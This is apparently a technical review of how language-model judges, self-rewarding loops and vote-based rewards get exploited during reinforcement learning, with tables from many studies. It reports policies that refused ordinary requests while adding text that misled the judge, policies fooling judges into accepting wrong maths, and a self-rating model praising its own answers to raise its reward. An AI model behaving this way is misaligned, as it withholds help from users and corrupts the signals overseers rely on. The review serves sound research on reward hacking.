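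The judges that did not reason failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies eventually received the highest possible score from their training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, much as larger reward models did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline.

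With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read the answers of one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge about whether the refusal was justified. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern, so the rising scores did not show that reasoning had solved the problem.

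GPT-OSS-120B kept scoring these answers highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, also rated them above a baseline model's answers 89.6% of the time, which placed an 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them, nearly matching OpenAI's o3. The policies based on the two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard.

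The small judges probably inherited the gold judge's weaknesses when they imitated its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool a small judge would also fool the gold judge. Consistent with this, when the team trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning but no imitation, the policies trained against them did not reach high gold scores. Those policies raised only the scores they received from their training judges, as policies trained against non-reasoning judges had done.

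The judges' accuracy before policy training did not predict these outcomes. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | gold score falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | gold score falls |
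| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | no high gold score |
| 4B, reasoning with imitation | 85.9 | high gold score |
| 8B, reasoning with imitation | 89.3 | high gold score |

The judge with the highest agreement, a 14B model with rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B, still led to ordinary reward hacking, while one of the judges with the lowest agreement led to high gold scores. The fixed set contained answers from existing models, so it could not test how the judges would respond to the unusual answers that the policies later learned to write.

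The same weakness could affect other experiments that use a model as the gold measure. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study is probably harder to fool because its members come from three companies, and because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three reject it. But under that rule, a single mistaken acceptance hides the exploitation. The success with GPT-4.1 shows that a policy can fool a judge it has never trained against. Reading a sample of the answers, which takes little effort, exposed the problem here.

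### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

An answer key avoids this problem because a wrong number won't match it, however persuasive the solution is. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) used an answer key to study fixed judges that see a mathematics problem and a proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang asked whether hacking depends on the judge's accuracy or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. If it depends on the gap in ability, as recent work on debate training suggests, a judge becomes less safe as the policy improves, even if its accuracy stays the same.

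The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, respectively. Wang paired them with eight judges from three model families, for twelve pairings in total, and ran each pairing two to four times. The judge answered yes or no when asked whether a solution was correct, and its probability of "yes" determined the reward.

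Wang measured each judge's initial accuracy by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer from the policy above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that each judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC at start | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (33% at start) |
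|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the scoring program marked wrong, the first mistake was a wrong method in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54. In most pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policy was not succeeding by writing more.

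#### Was the judge to blame?

None of the twelve pairings raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The judges' rewards may have been poor for training, or the policies may have been unable to learn much in 150 steps. To separate these explanations, Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges seem to have limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress may have had little to do with the judges, although they can still explain why its accuracy fell in most of the pairings.

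Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but it overstated progress. During training, the policy sampled its answers with some randomness, while the tests on new problems used its most probable answers. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points on sampled answers but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, on its most probable ones. It had become more consistent at giving answers it already favoured, without clearly getting better at mathematics. This also happened early in training with the answer key.

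#### What twelve pairings can show

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of the remaining room for error the policy had used:

fooled fraction = (current acceptance of wrong answers − initial acceptance) / (1 − initial acceptance)

With the Qwen2.5 3B judge in the table, this is (0.86 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.81. Across the twelve pairings, more accurate judges tended to be harder to fool. The rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the fooled fraction in steps 101–150 was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the fooled fraction and the gap in ability between judge and policy was −0.30, with an interval that included zero (−0.80 to 0.34).

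Two comparisons planned in advance also provide evidence against the gap as the main cause. In the first, the smaller policy's gap to the Qwen2.5 3B judge was wider than the larger policy's gap to the 7B judge. If the gap controlled the speed of hacking, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled fraction of one half, but it took about 26 steps and the larger one took about 90. The second comparison had a result in the same direction.

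However, the sample is too small to rule out the gap. The twelve pairings share eight judges and two policies, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither AUC nor the gap clearly correlated with how soon hacking began. The experiment also barely tests judges that are less capable than the model they grade, which is where the gap matters most, because only one judge was smaller than its policy and it could solve about as many problems.

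Accuracy also did not explain all the differences between judges. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy's fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

Wang's result may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome of training, because the two studies compared different kinds of judges. Wang's judges had not been adapted to the task, differed widely in accuracy, and were tested on the policy's own answers. Liu and colleagues' judges had all learned from the same gold judge, and most were within a few points of one another. Developers may be able to use measured accuracy to avoid very poor judges, but not to predict which of several good ones will remain reliable during training.

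A much larger judge may give better results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter judge, without access to correct answers, to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. On problems that the policy mostly failed, its accuracy was still rising after 50 steps, although it did less well than when trained with an answer key. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when 17% were. The experiment used a single run, and some of Wang's policies took about 50 steps to start fooling their judges.

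Even an accurate judge can do lasting damage if its errors are concentrated in one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned either to answer factual questions from memory or to decline. When the judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. But when one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, the policy then declined to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The policy's overall accuracy and rate of declining did not reveal the problem.

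## Models that judge their own answers

When a policy grades its own answers, every update to the policy also changes the judge. The update may correct some of the judge's mistakes or make them more frequent.

In the best-known version of this idea, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta used one model both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. They argued that a frozen reward model is limited by the human preferences it learned from and cannot improve while the policy does. Grading an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge.

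### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a version of the model justify and score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the examples in which its scores gave the same ranking. Each self-rewarding round then had five steps:

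1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal.
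5. DPO trained the model to prefer the winner of each pair, and the resulting model began the next round.

Suppose the judge's scores for the four answers average 4.33, 4.00, 3.67 and 3.00. The first and last answers become a preference pair, and the other two go unused. DPO uses only which answer in the pair won, so the judge's errors matter when they change which answer scores highest or lowest.

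The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. A separate model wrote the prompts, and a third, Anthropic's Claude 2, helped decide when each round should end. The team saved a copy of the model being trained every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy, so that an outside judge could stop a round that was going wrong.

### Better and longer answers

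The table shows the model before self-rewarding training and after each of the two rounds. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
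| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled. Team members also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and the model's advantage over a baseline trained only on the human-written answers grew with each round.

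The model became a slightly better judge even though the rounds included no new examples of grading. But most of its skill came from human data. The baseline agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The grading examples added 13.6 percentage points before the loop began, and the two rounds added only 3.0. The second round slightly reduced how often an answer with a perfect score was also people's favourite.

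Answers more than doubled in length, although the scoring prompt reserved its fifth point for answers "without extraneous information". Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length may have contributed to the win rates. Both judges, GPT-4 and the trained model, may overrate long answers.

Accuracy fell slightly on several tests with answer keys, including the two in the table, and stayed level on MMLU. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little in common with these tests. They also found little or no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning on AlpacaEval, and concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

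### A judge of judgements

Self-rewarding training improves the model's judging only as a side effect. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, expected this to limit progress, because a policy whose answers improve beyond what its judge can assess has little left to learn from the judge and may start to exploit it. They gave the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, which compares two of the model's own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

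"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" used Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the Llama 2 70B in "Self-Rewarding Language Models", and 5,000 prompts per round. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the same model acted as a meta-judge and compared the judgements in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers ranked the judgements from these comparisons and used the best and worst as a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). The model trained on these pairs and on pairs of answers at the same time.

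Wu and colleagues also added a rule to stop answers from getting longer. If the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 3.0, a typical setting counts every answer above 4.08 as about equally good, and the shortest of these wins. The loser is the longest answer that scores below 3.72. The rule overrides the judge's choice when the scores are close, and it works because the researchers already knew about the length bias.

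The next table compares this method with self-rewarding training that used the same length rule but no meta-judge. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the benchmark judge's bias toward longer answers.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
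| Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |

In the fourth round, progress almost stopped without the meta-judge, while the AlpacaEval score was still rising with it. The version with the meta-judge led by only 1.8 points on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Both benchmarks also used an AI judge for scoring.

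When Wu and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, an outside reward model four times the model's size, the first round ended at 24.6% on AlpacaEval, slightly below the starting point. They suspect that Starling's own length bias was responsible.

#### How the meta-judge went wrong

When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were the same, the share of cases in which it chose whichever judgement came first rose from 48% to 88%, even though the team had corrected for order.

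Training on the meta-judge's choices then passed its preference for high scores to the judge, whose average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. This inflation was a problem because the scale stops at 5, so high scores bunch together and the judge has trouble separating good answers from better ones. The judge also gave scores such as 4.75, which partly reduced the problem, although its instructions specified whole numbers.

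Wu and colleagues trained the model to judge only in the first two rounds. In the last two, they trained it only on pairs of answers. They report that position bias prevented further improvement in the third round.

It is also unclear how much the meta-judge improved the judging. The final meta-rewarded model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of the 170 answer pairs for which GPT-4 had given a consistent verdict, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarded model. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. When each model chose its own best and worst answers for GPT-4 to compare, meta-rewarding had a clear lead in the second round, but by the fourth the two methods were nearly equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last in later rounds.

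A meta-judge with the same weights as the judge will share many of its blind spots. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared model biases among the main remaining problems.

### Beyond a few rounds

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of self-rewarding training and Wu and colleagues ran four, too few to show its long-term effects. Later methods have produced further gains. *SERL* (2025) has the model compare its answers in pairs, rewards each answer according to how many others it beats, and separately rewards the judge for coherent verdicts. This raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%.

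Other researchers have seen repeated rounds do damage. Yijiang Li (2026), in *Co-RL*, warns that training only on self-generated feedback can reinforce a model's biases, make its answers more alike and end in collapse. Co-RL instead trains several models that share no parameters and reward one another. Using models of different families and sizes made their errors less correlated and reduced the risk of collapse. Without answer keys, the method produced average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% on seven text benchmarks.

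Yuan and colleagues used a fixed model to write their prompts, but some systems also generate their own questions, and these can deteriorate too. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Jinyuan Li, Chengsong Huang and colleagues found that invalid mathematical questions became more common with each round. Filtering for questions on which the model's answers agreed raised the share of invalid questions in the training data. The model also kept generating the same question in different words, which checks for similar wording missed. The team's remedy included using a frozen copy of the original model to look for repetitions.

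*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that use their own improvements to improve further. Wen finds that these systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. She concludes that existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates, and names feedback quality and independent validation among the main constraints.

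### When a bias grows

A simple recursion illustrates why some biases level off while others run away. Let b be the undeserved credit that the model, acting as judge, gives to some feature of an answer, such as a bulleted list. After one round of training,

b(next) = g·b + c

Here g is how much of the current bias one round passes on, and c is fresh bias that the round adds for other reasons. With invented values of b = 0.1 at the start and c = 0.1, the results depend heavily on g:

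| Round | Bias if g = 0.7 | Bias if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 3.22 |

When g is below 1, the bias settles at c / (1 − g), here about 0.33, which is more than three times the initial bias because each round adds some back. The bias disappears only if g is below 1 and c is zero. When g is above 1, each round adds more bias than the last. The two cases look fairly similar after one round, so the difference is easy to miss in a short experiment.

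A bias passes from one round to the next only if it changes which answers win, training on those answers changes the model, and the changed model judges differently. The third step is possible only because the policy and the judge share weights. Yuan and colleagues' model became a better judge from training on answers alone, so learning to write answers can affect how a model judges them. A preference for lists or long answers could carry over in the same way, and self-preference could strengthen the effect.

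In practice, g would rise as the answers to a prompt became closer in quality, and fall once nearly all of them contained the favoured feature.

#### Estimating g

The published results aren't enough to determine g, and the data on answer length illustrate why. Under the recursion, each change in b is g times the previous change. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, average length grew by 460 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second, which would imply a g of about 2.2. But the second round used 1.75 times as many training pairs, and some of the extra length may have been useful. Under Wu and colleagues' length rule, average length stayed close to 2,000 characters for all four rounds.

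The meta-judge's growing preference for high scores is a clearer case of increasing bias, but two measurements cannot show whether the round amplified an existing preference or created a new one.

Researchers could separate g from c by training copies of a model that start with different amounts of the same bias. They would need a fixed set of paired answers that differ only in the feature in question, and would measure b as the average difference in the scores the model gives the two answers in each pair. Suppose one copy starts at 0.1 and another at 0.3, and after one round they measure 0.17 and 0.31. The gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.14, so g is 0.7, and c is 0.17 − 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.10. Repeated runs would show how much of the result is due to chance. Repeating the round with a frozen copy of the model as judge would show how much of it depends on the judge changing during the round. People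 or a trusted outside measure would also have to confirm that the feature deserves no credit.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general way to make this kind of measurement. It breaks down the change in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning by the training pressures that cause it. This could help researchers tell whether long answers become more common because the judge rewards length or because length accompanies something else the judge rewards.

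### A proof that a poor start fades

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest theoretical support for repeated rounds of self-rewarding training. In its analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. In each round, the model compares pairs of its own answers by this reward and learns from them with a method similar to DPO. The updated model is then used for the next round.

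Their main quantity, the *policy condition number* κ, is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always 50%, κ is 2, and if it is always 1%, κ is 100. κ can be very large for long answers. If the most likely next token has a probability of 90% at every step, the 100-token answer made of those tokens has a probability of only about 0.003%, so κ is about 38,000.

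The first result concerns the limits of a single round. Training "fails" on a prompt if the updated model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 50% or less. Below that level, a model that always picks the most likely next token can miss its most likely complete answer. In the hardest cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which a single round fails is at least of the order of

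√(κ₀ · log |Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the starting condition number, |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from and n is the number of training examples. When κ₀ · log |Π| is as large as n, no self-rewarding method can reliably succeed in one round.

Repeated rounds overcome this limit. Fu and colleagues prove that the effect of the starting condition number shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls roughly as 1/√n. A low-confidence model can therefore become stable without outside feedback.

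The proof assumes that the set of possible models includes the ideal result of each update. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the model's confidence in its top answer stays above some minimum and exceeds its confidence in the second-ranked answer by some margin.

None of these assumptions requires the model's favourite answer to be correct. For example, a model might choose between two answers, giving the wrong one a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The wrong answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This is a success by Fu and colleagues' definition. The poor start that fades over the rounds is the model's initial lack of confidence, while its preference for the wrong answer becomes permanent.

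This process can still raise accuracy. Suppose the model's most probable answer has a probability of 60% on each of 100 such questions and is right on 70 of them. If the model samples its answers at random, it gets 54% right at first. After many rounds it almost always gives its most probable answer, so it gets about 70% right. Accuracy can rise no further because the most probable answers never change. Wang saw something similar with separate judges, where accuracy rose much more on sampled answers than on the policy's most probable ones.

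*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* examines how a model can reinforce its own mistakes by giving too much reward to wrong answers it is confident in. The paper attributes this to noisy rewards, rewards that depend too closely on the model's own predictions, and the model's tendency to over-reward wrong answers more than it under-rewards correct ones.

The theorem does not directly cover the training that Yuan and colleagues used. Their model scored answers in words against written criteria, so it could give a higher score to an answer that it would rarely have written. Training on these scores might correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often, which a reward based on probability alone cannot do. The scores can also introduce biases outside the theory, such as favouring longer answers.

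### Sixty runs without criteria

Yuan and colleagues' scoring prompt told the model what to look for, but Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the criteria. He used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,400 prompts, most of them about the model itself. The prompts included questions about its feelings, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose the answer's reward, from 0 to 9.

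In 30 runs, the follow-up question asked only what reward the model would give its answer. In the other 30, the question told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The reply containing the rating earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high ratings.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet they produced different personas. Some models claimed human-like feelings, while others expressed bliss, love of the universe or loyalty to the Party. One wrote nonsensical strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained versions claimed to be anything from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Most were largely consistent in how they answered different questions.

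One model that rated its own answers learned to praise them within the answers themselves, announcing a complete draft and "a full Band 10/10". It could influence its rating this way without changing the rating process. Africa and Ting, in *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, analyse this problem formally and identify conditions under which an agent gains more by controlling its reward than by doing the task.

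The runs may develop different personas because the model judges its own answers as it trains. Random sampling gives each run slightly different answers early on. If the model then rates its new habits more highly, these small differences can grow, since no criterion holds the runs to a common standard. But random drift could also produce different personas without this amplification, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

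Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. The ratings also started near the top of the scale. The untrained model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 test replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. A larger model, or prompts about ordinary tasks, might give very different results.

The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. These claims need particular care because many versions also tended to answer "Yes" to any question. Zhong therefore also reported results without the versions that said yes too often. He thinks a model of this size is probably not a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), but stresses that no one understands the question well.

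Researchers can deliberately steer self-rewarding training towards the same kind of claim by choosing the criteria. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used GRPO with a rubric that rewarded models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and the models learned to express them more.

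## Agreement and confidence used as rewards

Several practical methods calculate a policy's reward from how often its answers agree, or how confident it is in each token. Like the method Fu and colleagues analysed, they don't judge the answers in words.

### Rewards without a verdict

The most widely used of these rewards is a majority vote. The policy answers the same question several times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one takes the place of the answer key. The reward for a solution y is

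r(y) = 1 if the final answer in y is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

If 14 of 32 solutions give 72 as their final answer and no other answer is as common, those 14 each get a reward of 1 and the other 18 get 0. In a softer version, each solution's reward is the fraction of solutions with the same answer, so the 14 would each get 14/32, or about 0.44.

Confidence rewards, unlike voting, do not need short final answers that a program can match. One is the negative of the policy's average *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so the 90–10 split gets the higher reward. Another, *self-certainty*, is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over tokens to the policy's distribution. It is 0 for the even split and 0.51 for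 the 90–10 split. Both rewards rise as the policy puts more probability on fewer tokens, whether or not the answer is right.

### Why agreement works at first

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. An answer that keeps coming up is therefore more likely to be right than one that appears once.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on benchmark questions without the answers by using a majority vote, rewarding sampled solutions that matched the most common answer. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong solutions differed from it and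 correctly received a reward of 0.

When the majority answer is wrong, majority voting incorrectly rewards the samples that give it and incorrectly denies a reward to the samples that give the right answer. If these make up 17% and 3% of the samples, only 20% of the rewards are incorrect. If the wrong answer's share grows to 90%, at least 90% of the rewards are incorrect. Majority voting is therefore fairly safe while mistakes are scattered, but training on it concentrates the answers.

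Drawing more samples does not correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers and proves that a larger vote is more likely to select whichever answer the policy already gives more often. If the policy gives the right answer with probability 0.4, that answer has at most a 28% chance of winning the vote with 64 samples and at most a 0.6% chance with 256.

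### How a wrong majority locks in

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer with probability 0.4, the right answer with probability 0.3, and other answers with a combined probability of 0.3. Each update multiplies the majority answer's weight by 1.5 and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After one update, the wrong answer has probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5 and the right one has 0.25. After two, they have 0.6 and 0.2.

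On another question, the first two probabilities are swapped, so the right answer starts at 0.4. The same rule now helps:

| Updates | Question 1: wrong majority answer | Question 1: right answer | Question 2: right majority answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 46% |
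| 10 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 49% |

Average accuracy rises throughout, although the policy almost stops giving the right answer to the first question.

The example assumes that the most probable answer always wins the vote. With 32 samples, the right answer to the first question would initially win about one vote in five by chance, and training would reinforce it when it did. After two updates, it would win less than 1% of the time. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this process as a race between the leading answers.

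He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the general rule. If the majority answer has probability p and the KL penalty has weight λ, the ideal update from the current policy gives it a new probability of

p(next) = p·e^(1/λ) / (p·e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

A weight of about 2.5 gives the multiplier of 1.5 in the example. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 if that answer stays the same and every update makes some progress. They trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed in any run, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to about 99% after 50 steps.

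*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy on individual problems in mathematics benchmarks. In the main analysis, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. The losses were greatest for weak models. Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, even though its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably, got worse on 0.8%.

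Lin and colleagues propose the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that needs no answer key. It rose while answers were competing and dropped before accuracy fell. Their method gives less weight to unstable votes, gives some credit to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested answer becomes dominant. With this method, the share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. But the flip rate also drops when a policy settles on the right answer, so a drop doesn't show whether the answer is right or wrong.

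### Learning more than the votes contain

In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of single answers after training was more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of the original majority vote. Training that only made each majority answer more probable could not have raised accuracy above that of the original vote, so what a policy learns from one question must affect its answers to others.

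Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, which compares updates based on majority votes with updates based on true answers in five models. Wrong votes pushed the models in unrelated directions on different questions, so the errors largely cancelled when training averaged over a batch. Apart from this noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors share a direction, regardless of how many there are. However, the match holds only for individual updates, and training on true answers still produced better results in the end.

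He and colleagues found the same contrast between training questions and new ones. When they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward, its most probable answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. They also trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and its score on AIME 2024 still improved.

### Collapse into a single answer

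Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared majority votes with true answers as rewards over longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 solutions per vote, and tested it on other competition problems. Training on votes matched the best results from true answers and roughly doubled the model's initial accuracy on two of these training sets, 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 919 from past AIME competitions.

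The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, mostly from a platform for competition training. At first, accuracy rose about as fast with votes as with true answers. With votes, it peaked after about 400–600 steps, at roughly 75% of the final level with true answers, and then collapsed. Meanwhile, the model's reward from its own votes jumped to the maximum. Its solutions had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse.

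A policy that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. Once all 32 solutions to a question agree, their rewards are equal, so the votes provide no signal that could undo the collapse. This collapse goes further than lock-in, where a policy becomes certain of one answer to each question but its answers to different questions can still differ.

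#### Stopping or delaying the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Early stopping.** They held out 1% of DAPO with true answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its best too.
- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model once and trained on those throughout. Training remained stable and performed about as well as with votes from the changing policy.
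- **Easier problems.** They kept only the easiest third of DAPO, judged either by the model's accuracy or by how strongly its answers agreed. Training on these problems for three passes avoided the collapse and came close to the results from true answers on the full set.

Fixed labels remove the reward for a constant answer, because the policy has to match a different stored answer for each question. Freezing a confidence score does not have this effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a study in which a policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for all 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, training with the changing scorer also collapsed.

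In another study covered by the synthesis, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they picked problems at random. Methods without any outside signal delayed collapse but could not correct a majority answer that was consistently wrong.

Outside checks can instead change the vote itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check solutions before the vote, so that a common wrong answer can be outvoted. Even an inaccurate check can help. In *Checking the Checkers*, only 25–39% of the solutions a tool accepted were correct. Using the tool's verdicts to weight the votes still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the solutions it rejected made results worse.

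### When these rewards help

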